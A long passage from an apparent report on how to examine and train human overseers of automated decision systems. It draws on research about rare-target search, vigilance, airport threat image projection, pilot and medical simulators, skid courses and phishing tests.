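If ability holds steady, an exam full of failures can measure it, as the simulator did for the emergency doctors as a group. But the exam's hit rate doesn't reflect ability alone, because it also depends on candidates' threshold for reporting a failure, which they adjust to the frequent failures in the exam. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Participants became more willing to report a target, and false alarms rose. An exam with too many failures could therefore make a sound overseer seem too quick to raise an alarm.

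People can also miss a failure by giving up the search too early. Clara might open a file, see a monthly pension of 14,000 euros and let it pass because the system is nearly always right, or she might never open the file. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff found that answers leading up to a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than those leading up to a hit.

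Speed cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiment with 98% targets, people gave the frequent "yes" answers no faster than usual but still made more false alarms. Wolfe's group also penalised volunteers for answering too fast, and miss rates stayed fairly high. Both mechanisms probably contribute. An exam could separate them by recording which files a candidate opened and which decisions they flagged. Someone who opens the right files but still approves the decision needs a different remedy from someone who doesn't open them.

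### Remedies

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help volunteers find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. Only one worked, according to the 2017 study *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That method interrupted the long stretches of rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and volunteers learned after each picture whether they had been right. The bursts lowered volunteers' threshold for reporting a target, and it stayed lower when targets became rare again. Volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if their ability had not changed. The review from Wolfe's group mentions some evidence that the bursts also help at airports.

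Incentives can also move the threshold. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still had more influence. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) names two more remedies in its title. False feedback means telling people that they missed targets that were never there. An employer who did this would soon lose the staff's trust, though it may be acceptable in a laboratory.

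Accurate feedback can strengthen the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they heard "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times. In some experiments on road hazards and blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback. Overseers seldom learn right away whether they were right, which might spare them part of the effect. But radiologists also get little feedback, and they missed 30% of the cancers.

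A second overseer is an alternative to simulated incidents. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) compared double reading, in which two people read each image, with catch trials, which are extra images known to contain a target. The catch trials did not improve detection over double reading. An office that can afford two overseers may gain as much from adding the second as from testing the first.

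### How attention declines over a watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth noticed that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) recounts. Later laboratory studies often found a decline after only 15 to 20 minutes. Buser writes that this research is probably why European Union rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time.

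Researchers disagree about whether people on a long watch lose the ability to detect signals or raise their threshold for reporting them. Many studies measured only the detection rate, which falls in either case, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*. A higher threshold also lowers the number of false alarms, so counting them can distinguish the two, but only when people make enough false alarms for a drop to show. In many of these tasks they make almost none, so a shift in threshold looks like a loss of ability.

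Thomson and colleagues tested this with a task described in *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review. People watched a stream of words and responded to any four-legged animal. For one group, the researchers included some animals without four legs, which are easy to respond to by mistake. When the researchers analyzed all the words together, people's ability to identify the four-legged animals seemed to decline over time. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, people's threshold for responding still rose, but their ability to tell the two apart did not decline.

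Screeners' results look similar. Buser and colleagues had professionals inspect bags in a laboratory for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes and some without. Ability did not decline in either group, though those without breaks reported more distress. The team then let 22 airport screeners work for up to an hour at a stretch for four months. Across 1,170 sessions, the hit rate fell as a session went on only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same for sessions of up to half an hour, with a drop of two percentage points when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

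The 22 screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and on average they stopped after 35 minutes. The longest sessions may therefore come from their better days, which would hide some of the decline. The results still suggest that an overseer with a manageable queue can stay alert for longer than 20 minutes, and that an exam should include a period at the busiest pace the job requires.

These experiments treat an hour as a long session, which is short by the standards of real oversight. None of them made people wait months for a failure. Airport records can't supply that evidence either, because airports show their screeners fictional threats all the time.

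### Fictional threats at airports

*Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The fictional threats make targets less rare, which should make screeners more willing to report a threat, and are also used to score their performance on real duty. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

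Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. By their ratings, about a third looked unrealistic, because the threat was badly placed (a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe) or because no terrorist would hide it there. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. So a screener could score well partly by learning to spot badly edited images.

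Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how far the scores can be trusted in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In the early years, about 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By the formula for test length given earlier, that implies a correlation of only about 0.02 between screeners' results on any two threats, so an employer can learn almost nothing from one hit or miss. The correlation between two of the Canadian exam's conversations was much higher, at 0.17.

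A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. Reaching that level took 159 threats in the first half-year and 324 in the last, because hit rates rose towards 90% and the screeners' scores bunched together. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the stock images. By the last half-year, 82% of them were seeing too few threats to reach 0.8.

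The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 such tests. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on fictional threats, the odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half, which would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

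This is good evidence that the score reflects a real skill, but it doesn't quite show that the score predicts later performance, because Buser and colleagues used fictional threats from both before and after each covert test. Hit rates were also higher for fictional threats than for real items, so a screener who finds 90% of fictional threats will probably find a smaller share of real items. The system also did not record usable data on false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of water. The airport therefore could not tell a screener who is good at spotting threats from one who rejects every bag.

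### Mannequins in swimming pools

Some pools test lifeguards on duty by sinking a mannequin without warning and timing their reactions. Few of these times seem to be public, so it is hard to say how well lifeguards do, or whether those who quickly notice a mannequin also quickly notice a drowning child.

Such tests are needed. The 2010 article *Lifeguards* cites an industry estimate of more than 500 drownings a year at guarded pools in the United States. Anecdotal evidence suggests that in most cases the lifeguard did not notice the person in trouble.

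A sunken mannequin tests more of the job than a fictional gun does. The lifeguard has to notice it, decide that it is not a child playing and go into the water, while a screener only presses a button. The drill also measures how long the lifeguard takes, which is more informative than a hit or a miss and can be compared with a professional standard. Several agencies recommend a "10:20 rule" that includes scanning the water within ten seconds, as Smith, Obine and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards*.

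Lifeguards also watch one continuous scene. Paavola and Moore (2025) note in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* that in most experiments on rare targets, people judge separate images for about two seconds each. An overseer who approves benefit decisions one by one works like a baggage screener, while one who watches a screen of changing totals works more like a lifeguard. Watching totals involves no separate normal cases to count, so examiners would have to count false alarms per hour.

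*Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour* (2024) describes a lifeguard simulator that shows what such an exam might look like. The candidate watches 32 moving bathers for a continuous hour. Occasionally one of them sinks over 30 seconds, then resurfaces and swims on, so a candidate who was looking elsewhere cannot catch it afterward. An exam for overseers could likewise let a fault pass through the system and into the archive.

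### How many staged failures a certificate needs

Suppose examiners want to show that a candidate catches more than 95% of failures. A candidate whose true hit rate is exactly 95% catches *n* failures in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is higher, the examiners need this probability to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The candidate therefore has to catch 59 staged failures without a miss. If the examiners allow one miss, they have to add the probability of exactly one:

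0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which requires 93 failures. To show a hit rate above 99%, they need 299 without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so showing a false-alarm rate below 1% takes 299 normal cases without one. By comparison, a candidate who catches all six failures in a short exam has shown only a hit rate above about 61%.

These tests also fail many good candidates. Someone who really catches 99% of failures has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. With 93 failures and one miss allowed, the chance of passing rises to 76%. A 95% hit rate is also a demanding standard, given that screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and radiologists found 70% of the cancers inserted into their work. If a regulator would accept a hit rate above 70%, nine catches in a row would be enough to show it.

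The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, meaning that the candidate's chance of catching each one is the same whatever happened with the others. *Errors in visual search* (2024) suggests that this is reasonable for clearly visible targets, which people seem to miss almost at random, but not for hard-to-see targets, because people tend to miss the same ones again and again. For example, an overseer will catch either all or none of the failures that depend on knowing that pensions can arrive as yearly sums, so testing a candidate on fifty-nine versions of that failure reveals little more than testing them on one.

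Examiners can roughly allow for this by multiplying the number of failures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the factor that the Perth researchers used for girls at the same school. Here m is the number of failures of each kind, and ρ is the correlation between results within a kind. If m is about five and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the exam needs about 106 failures instead of 59, though no formula can correct for a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

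How long the exam takes depends on how rare the failures are. If a candidate needs one minute per case, 59 failures take this long:

| Share of cases that are failures | Cases needed | Time at one minute per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 118 | 2 hours |
| 3 in 100 | about 2,000 | 4 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59,000 | nearly 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 590,000 | nearly 5 years |

An office that handles 10,000 applications a year would need 59 years to encounter that many failures at the last rate. No exam can make failures as rare as they are in real work and still include enough of them to judge one person.

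Seeding live work with known failures, as airports do, solves part of the problem. If three in every 100 items were staged failures, the same office could show its overseer 59 of them in about ten weeks. But an overseer who meets a staged failure almost every day no longer works where failures are rare, and so will probably have a lower threshold for flagging them. The measured hit rate applies only while the office keeps staging failures.

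## Which skills carry over from the simulator to live work

An employer who bought a simulated benefits office for exams would probably use it for training too. The training would be worth the cost only if the skills carried over to live work. The evidence that they do is good for routine procedures, but much weaker for recognising a failure that nobody has announced.

### Bathing a doll, then a baby

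In *Preliminary Evaluation of the Step‐by‐Step Parenting Program*, Feldman, Cappon and colleagues (2025) used a RealCare Baby doll to teach newborn care to two pregnant women in Canada with intellectual disabilities, whom they call Wendy and Sara. A parent educator visited each woman at home once or twice a week. The educator demonstrated a task on the doll, let the woman try it, and told her which steps she had got right. Each task had a checklist of steps, and the score was the percentage done correctly. Training on a task ended once the woman had scored at least 80% twice in a row.

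| Task | Doll, before training | Doll, during training | Own baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendy: sponge bath | 58% | 92% | 86% |
| Wendy: ear and nose care | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Sara: sponge bath | 51% | 84% | 84% |
| Sara: dressing | 52% | 74% | 81% |
| Sara: treating cradle cap | 27% | 74% | 89% |

Both women could use the skills on their newborns without having trained on the babies. The researchers started training on different tasks at different times, and scores on each task rose only after training on it began. Getting used to the doll therefore can't explain much of the improvement.

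The study had only two participants, and some of the practice came after the births. Wendy was still practicing ear and nose care on the doll when her baby arrived, and Sara began training on cradle cap, a scaly rash on the scalp, after her baby was born. Both women knew someone was scoring them, so the results show what they could do but may not reflect what they did when alone.

The percentage of steps done correctly also doesn't show whether someone missed the most important one. In three of Sara's tests with the doll, the educator had to intervene because Sara had forgotten to check the temperature of the bath water. Someone could miss that step and still score well over 80%.

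Both women asked for the doll to be switched off, so it never cried or squirmed. They practised carrying out a known task, but not working out what a crying baby needs. An overseer could likewise learn to hold back a batch of refusal letters by following a list until the steps were familiar, without knowing when to do it.

### Pooled results from medical training

Medicine has far more evidence. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies with 35,226 trainees, mostly doctors and medical students. The studies compared training on simulators, such as mannequins and virtual-reality devices, with no such training. The reviewers expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between average scores divided by the standard deviation.

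| What researchers measured | All studies (95% confidence interval) | Randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Technique in a simulator | 1.09 (1.03 to 1.16), 426 studies | 0.98, 87 trials |
| Technique with real patients | 0.81 (0.66 to 0.96), 50 studies | 0.85, 30 trials |
| Results for patients | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.66), 32 studies | 0.37, 14 trials |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.98 means the average trained person does better than 84% of untrained people. The share is 80% for an effect of 0.85 and 64% for an effect of 0.37.

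The randomised trials are the better guide, because two thirds of the 609 studies only tested one group before and after training. In those trials, the effect on technique is nearly as large with real patients as in a simulator, which is good evidence of transfer. The effect on patient outcomes is much smaller but still worthwhile. However, the rows in the table come largely from different studies, so they do not show how the same trainees performed in the simulator and then on the ward.

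The first row also slightly overstates how much simulator training helps. In 86% of the studies of technique, researchers tested people on the same simulator they had trained on, so part of the gain may be familiarity with that machine. The comparison groups received no equivalent training, so some of the benefit may come from extra teaching of any kind.

Skills seem to transfer best to the task that people practised. In seven studies, technique in the simulator was worse after training. Cook and colleagues note that in two of these, the researchers trained people in one procedure and tested them on another. For example, people trained in removing a gallbladder were tested on removing an appendix, another abdominal operation that looks similar to an outsider.

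Later reviewers asked whether it helps to make trainees reach a set standard before they move on, as Wendy and Sara did. In *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025) compared such training with other simulator training and described its advantage as large for skill, but small for behaviour in practice and for patients. The small effects can still matter to a patient. In one trial, doctors trained this way had lower odds of causing bleeding or liver damage when they removed gallbladders from real patients.

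Most of this research is about manual skills. Of the 609 studies, 158 covered training in keyhole surgery and only 33 covered training in communication or teamwork. The pooled figures are therefore better evidence of whether an overseer will manage to stop a system correctly than of whether the overseer will realise it needs stopping.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Simulations can also teach more complex skills. Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues pooled 145 studies from higher education and found an effect size of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.02). But students know from the course which skills they will need. Airline pilots are a harder test of simulator training, because they practise emergencies throughout their careers and have to recognise the real ones without being told.

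In a 2013 study, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert write in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?* that the emergencies were a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind, and an engine failure. Each pilot faced these emergencies as they are presented in airline training, and all 18 responded correctly.

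The same pilots then faced the same emergencies in circumstances their training had not covered. They often struggled or made critical errors, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reports in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Their responses were less appropriate and varied far more from pilot to pilot. An examiner who had seen only their earlier responses would have concluded that all 18 were ready for a stall, and could not have told the stronger pilots from the weaker ones.

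The second set of emergencies was less expected and less familiar than the first, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. It also doesn't show that different training would have helped, since all the pilots had trained in the usual way. The gap may well be wider in the air, because pilots who enter a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes planning extra surprising scenarios because it was expected to be hard to surprise enough pilots.

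An earlier simulator study by Nikolic and Sarter, described by Haslbeck and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Twelve Boeing 747 pilots faced an unexpected and difficult instruction to climb and two situations in which they could lose track of what the plane's automation was doing. Every pilot struggled at some point, and nearly all failed to diagnose the situation properly. Captains did no better than first officers.

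Failures of this kind have killed people, as in 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed in Clarence Center, New York, after an unexpected stall. Pilots are taught to lower the nose in a stall, but the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic safety system, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*.

### Why predictable drills leave a gap

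Dealing with an emergency involves recognising it and then responding. If the instructor announces an engine failure, or the pilot knows that one always comes after take-off, the pilot gets practice in responding but hardly any in recognising. Geven said that people "don't just have" recognition skills and need to learn them.

The chance of handling a failure well is roughly the chance of recognising it multiplied by the chance of then responding correctly. If Anna would recognise 40% of the heating-aid system's failures and respond correctly to 70% of those, she would handle 28% well. A predictable drill that raised her rate of correct responses to 98% would increase that total to only 39%, while training that instead raised her recognition rate to 70% would increase it to 49%. Yet the drill would look very effective in an exam that announced each failure, because she would respond correctly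 98% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to vary the scenarios and stop announcing them. In a 2018 experiment, Landman and colleagues trained one group of pilots with unpredictable and varied scenarios and another with more predictable ones. The first group did better in a later surprise test. This is the most direct support for the remedy, because it compares two ways of training rather than two ways of testing. But the surprise test also took place in a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit carries over to real flights.

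Varied practice teaches people more of the forms a failure can take, and it may also make surprise less frightening. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites Landman and colleagues for the idea that practice with varied, unexpected scenarios could weaken the fear that makes a startled pilot's reaction worse. An overseer at a desk is in no physical danger, but one who finds that 3,000 pensioners have been wrongly refused may still do the first thing that comes to mind.

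Instructors cannot rehearse every possible surprise. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for Europe's aviation regulator, describes how Janeen Kochan and two colleagues analysed incident and accident reports to find the causes of surprise in flight. They concluded that almost any factor or combination of factors could cause it. NLR therefore argues that training should not be limited to particular events and should be useful beyond the events pilots practise.

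NLR and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for pilots to use after any surprise. They trained 40 KLM pilots in it within the time of an ordinary refresher session and watched them in simulated test flights. The pilots became better at tasks such as collecting information after an unexpected event, and classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone. All 40 were volunteers, so the results may look better than they would across the airline. In another experiment, Haslbeck and colleagues found that volunteers were among the best performers, ahead of many pilots the airline had picked at random.

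A general technique may be especially useful to AI overseers because new versions of a system can fail in new ways. But it cannot replace knowledge of the system. An overseer who calmly collects information still has to know that a monthly pension of 14,000 euros is suspicious.

Unpredictable scenarios are harder to score fairly. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that familiar, standardised scenarios give instructors objective criteria. If one candidate gets an obvious failure and another a subtle one, their scores are not comparable. An exam could give every candidate the same faults but vary when they occur and what the candidate is doing at the time. NLR lists examples for pilots, such as a sudden tailwind that sets off a stall warning while the crew are busy with a briefing.

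### How realistic the simulator has to be

Realistic simulators are expensive, so it matters whether they train people better. The medical reviews do not settle this. Cook and colleagues planned to compare more and less realistic simulators but could not find a way to rate realism consistently, partly because a simulator can be realistic in some respects and crude in others.

Cheap equipment sometimes works as well as expensive equipment. In an American trial, 110 medical students learned to deliver babies on either an expensive, complex mannequin or a low-cost model that an instructor wears. Their supervisors found no difference in how well the two groups carried out the steps of a delivery. Feldman and colleagues likewise suggest that a plain doll with lifelike skin and weight could replace the programmable one, because both women learned with it switched off. That would be sensible for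 sponge baths, but a silent doll can't be used to teach someone to respond to crying.

The kind of realism a simulator needs therefore depends on the skill. A surgical simulator needs instruments that move as they would in the body, because surgical skill is partly manual. An overseer's skill lies mainly in choosing what to look at and what to do about it. The simulator should therefore give candidates the same information as the real job, with the same delays and gaps, and the same options with the same drawbacks, all of which matter much more than visual details such as the colour of the buttons.

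Haslbeck and colleagues designed a scenario that shows how a simulator can force people to make choices under time pressure. Sixty airline crews were coming in to land in the simulator when a hydraulic system failed and left the landing gear stuck down. The extra drag doubled fuel use, which cut the remaining flying time by more than half. The crews had too little fuel to work through the long checklists at leisure, so they had to decide which steps to skip. The researchers also put the pilots in uniform and played recorded radio traffic, but the fuel shortage was what made the decision necessary.

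In a simulated benefits office, candidates would usually be short of time. A candidate might have 300 applications to clear by five o'clock, a software company that doesn't answer the phone, and a manager who asks why payments are late. Examiners could create these conditions with a spreadsheet, a telephone and an actor. An exact copy of the real screen would be worse training than this if a red light came on whenever a decision was wrong, because candidates would learn to wait for the light.

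NLR puts more trust in realistic equipment, and considers a lifelike device built for the particular job the most likely to teach skills that carry over to live work, at least for now. This may be right for flying, where pilots have to feel how the aircraft responds as well as decide what to do. But NLR also warns against putting too many technical malfunctions in a scenario, because they can distract from learning to manage stress in an unclear situation.

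### How long the skill lasts

A certificate may be valid for years, so its makers need to know how quickly people lose a skill they don't use. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues used their findings on skill retention to advise regulators who had to set minimum levels of experience, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014).

Sara retained a simple skill for months with some help. Over 18 weeks of follow-up, she averaged 81% for sponge baths with the doll and 84% with her baby, compared with 84% during training. However, she had asked for booster sessions, and mothers bathe and dress their babies often, so her scores are weak evidence about how well people retain a skill they first need months after learning it.

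Refreshers seem to matter even more for handling surprise. NLR and KLM could teach their technique in a single session but concluded that pilots would need to repeat the training for it to work better over time.

Two of the studies that Cook and colleagues pooled found no lasting advantage from the simulator in delayed tests. One tested people after three months and the other after two years, and in both the simulator group did worse on a measure of technique. The simulator group may have forgotten what they had learned, or the others may have caught up through the clinical training that everyone continued in the meantime. Someone overseeing an AI system who never sees it fail would not have that chance to catch up.

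Research is still weak on whether skills learned in simulation last in live work. *Development and decay of procedural skills in surgery* reviews whether simulation prevents the long-term loss of surgical skills. In a review of patient-safety training for nursing students, González-Sanz (2026) calls for long-term studies of whether such skills last in clinical settings.

The rarer failures are, the longer an overseer goes without practice. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the heating-aid office will have one failure a year on average. But if failures occur at random, about 37% of years and 14% of two-year periods will have none. An overseer certified in January could easily go until the following winter without using the skill.

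Regular drills would limit how long overseers go without practice. With one drill a year, an overseer will be an average of six months out of practice when a failure comes at a random time. With four drills a year, the average is about six weeks. To choose between these schedules, an employer would need to test overseers at different intervals after training and see when their performance drops below the standard. That time may differ between the steps of oversight, so someone might still know how to stop a system long after forgetting what a failure looks like.

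### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and intervening

The evidence for transfer is strongest for *intervening*. Halting a system, holding back letters and telling the software company all follow known steps, like the procedures that trainees learn on mannequins and later perform on patients. The evidence covers only procedures that stay the same, so a new version of the software might require new practice.

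The evidence that *noticing* carries over to live work is weaker. When failures are frequent in training, people mostly learn to raise the alarm on less evidence. To help them get better at telling failures from normal cases, trainers probably have to teach them how the system normally behaves. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, describe monitoring as making sense of a situation rather than scanning instruments, and argue that training should improve the pilot's understanding of what is going on. For example, an overseer who knows that refusals normally rise in October can tell that a similar rise in May is odd.

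For *diagnosing*, the evidence from simulators is promising, but there is little from live work. Nikolic and Sarter's study shows how hard diagnosis can be even for experienced pilots. Results from Landman and colleagues and from NLR suggest that varied practice and a habit of collecting information would help, but both teams tested pilots in simulators.

*Deciding* has the least evidence of carrying over. The American emergency doctors, for instance, made quite different decisions in the simulator and at work. Good decisions can also mean departing from what people have practised. When both engines of US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in 2009, the crew had about three minutes before they came down in the Hudson River, too little time to finish their checklists. A trainer can teach a checklist and test whether people remember it, but showing that someone has learned when to abandon it is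 much harder.

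## Tests and drills that made people worse

Training whose lessons don't carry over to live work wastes time and money. A *backfire* is worse because it leaves people more likely to make the mistake the training was supposed to prevent, as apparently happened with the doll programme in Western Australia. Researchers have also counted the later mistakes of drivers who took skid courses and office workers who received fake scam emails, so there is evidence on overconfidence and false reassurance. There is much less evidence on whether people learn only how to pass the test, whether they stop taking alarms seriously, and whether employers drop other safeguards once their staff hold a certificate.

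### Skid courses and overconfidence

On a skid course, drivers practise regaining control of a car on a slippery track. Norway included a skid course and a course on driving in the dark in both the basic phase of driver training and a later second phase. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, measured their effect on accidents. The courses in the basic phase made no difference. In the second phase, the skid course raised accident risk for a couple of years, while the dark-driving course lowered it. Both effects appeared only among men.

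Glad examined several courses and both sexes, so one of these results could be due to chance. The dark-driving result counts against the idea that any practice with danger makes drivers reckless. Perhaps a man who discovers how little his headlights show him slows down, while one who has steered out of a skid feels able to drive faster. Accident figures alone can't confirm this explanation.

Christensen and Glad (1996) later studied a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. Drivers who had taken it had a significantly higher accident risk than those who had not, but employers may have sent their worst drivers. To account for generally worse driving, the researchers also compared each group's risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry roads. This comparison and a third, statistical one both suggested that the course increased risk, but neither increase was statistically significant.

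The Finnish evidence does not show that skid training made new drivers less safe. Finland made the training compulsory in 1990, and researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half licensed in the year before the change and half in the year after. About three quarters replied. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety* reports that the training had no effect on accidents on slippery roads among men or women. The two groups drove in different winters, so a difference in weather could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

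*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, concludes that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland had either no effect or a harmful one. According to SWOV, the courses are too short to make the right reactions automatic, but drivers leave believing they have mastered them and take more risks.

A useful skill can still lead to more crashes. The number of crashes from skidding is the number of skids multiplied by the share that end in a crash. If a course lowers that share from 50% to 40%, the benefit disappears once trained drivers skid 25% more often, which they might do just by taking bends a little faster.

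A drill for AI overseers could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a day of staged failures raises the share of faults Anna handles well, among those she notices, from 70% to 90%. If she then feels so capable that she opens fewer files and notices a third fewer faults, she will handle 60 faults well for every 70 she handled well before. An exam that showed her each fault would measure only the improvement in how she handles them.

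As a remedy, the International Road Federation's *Training drivers to have the insight to avoid emergency situations* (2017) recommends teaching drivers to avoid emergencies instead of teaching them to regain control in one. This may be difficult, because students can learn a different lesson from the one their instructor intended. *Conflicting goals of skid training* (1996) tried to explain why skid courses had mostly failed by comparing how much instructors and students valued anticipating danger and manoeuvring. An instructor may want to show how easily a car slides, but a student who has just stopped a slide will probably remember stopping it best.

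### Phishing tests and false reassurance

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who falls for one sees a web page explaining the mistake. These imitations are seeded test items because they arrive unannounced among real work.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this practice at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 people. Only a randomly chosen half saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. The page told them that this had been an exercise, pointed out the clues they had missed, and offered a video and quizzes, both optional.

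| Outcome | No training page | Training page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on fake emails | 3,087 | 3,593 |
| Dangerous actions | 2,155 | 2,730 |
| People who clicked on two or more emails | 647 | 801 |

The groups were almost the same size, so people in the training group took dangerous actions about 27% more often. They did so on about 4.6% of emails, compared with about 3.7% in the other group, which is about one extra dangerous action per 100 emails. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the training group was more careless from the start.

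The researchers suspected that the training page gave people false reassurance. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Someone who believes that the company catches every attack has little reason to be careful. But few people answered, and the researchers didn't check whether those who felt safe clicked more.

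A later trial at an American hospital system found a small benefit instead. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, followed 19,789 employees through eight monthly tests. When people in the comparison group clicked on a fake link, they saw only an error message. The others saw one of four training pages, which were static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had fooled them. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The most persuasive email, about a change in vacation policy, fooled about 30% of people with or without training.

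More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Each additional static session an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later test, while completing an interactive session was associated with 19% lower odds. The static training may not have caused the extra failures, because employees chose whether to finish their sessions. Completing a static page took little more than pressing a button at the bottom, while the interactive version required an answer to every question, so the employees who finished it were probably more careful.

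The hospital employees also had to take an online security course every year. Those who had completed it within the past month failed the tests about as often as those who had not taken it in over a year. A certificate that overseers renewed annually through a similar course might therefore be weak evidence of how they work.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues found a clearer benefit from training. They sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Among people who fell for at least one, 7.9% of the untrained group (roughly ten people) fell for all three, compared with 0.7% (roughly one person) of those who saw a training page. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

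This trial also suggests why training helped. Some employees who failed saw no training page. Instead, they received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. They did about as well as the people who saw the page. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from being reminded of the threat, not from the advice on the page.

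The results may differ partly because reminders fade. Lain and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts 10 to 30 days, and in the six-week trial the next email often arrived within that time. In the 15-month trial, emails came about two months apart on average, so the reminder would usually have worn off. That could explain why the training page did not help, but not why people who saw it made more mistakes. False reassurance may explain the extra mistakes, since some employees interviewed in the six-week trial thought the page meant that the IT department had stopped a real attack.

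In the newest study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 tests sent to 19,341 staff at a large American university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

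That range depends heavily on the statistical model. A standard model that compares each person only with themselves gave the opposite result, a fall of almost 9 points. Hydari and colleagues rightly reject it, because such models are biased when each person contributes only a few observations. But everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking. The randomised trials are better evidence of whether training causes harm.

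The university data are more useful for comparing pages. The apparent harm almost disappeared when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email exploited and encouraged people to report suspicious messages. Nobody assigned these designs at random, but an employer could easily do so in a new trial.

Making the training compulsory might also help. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) reports that successful fake attacks fell by half within six months at 20 European companies where anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to work. However, the study had no untrained group for comparison, so the mix of emails or the summer holidays could account for some of the fall. The emails ranged from one that fooled 36% of recipients to two that fooled nobody. In the six-week trial, compulsory training brought no significant improvement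 among the employees most likely to fall for phishing.

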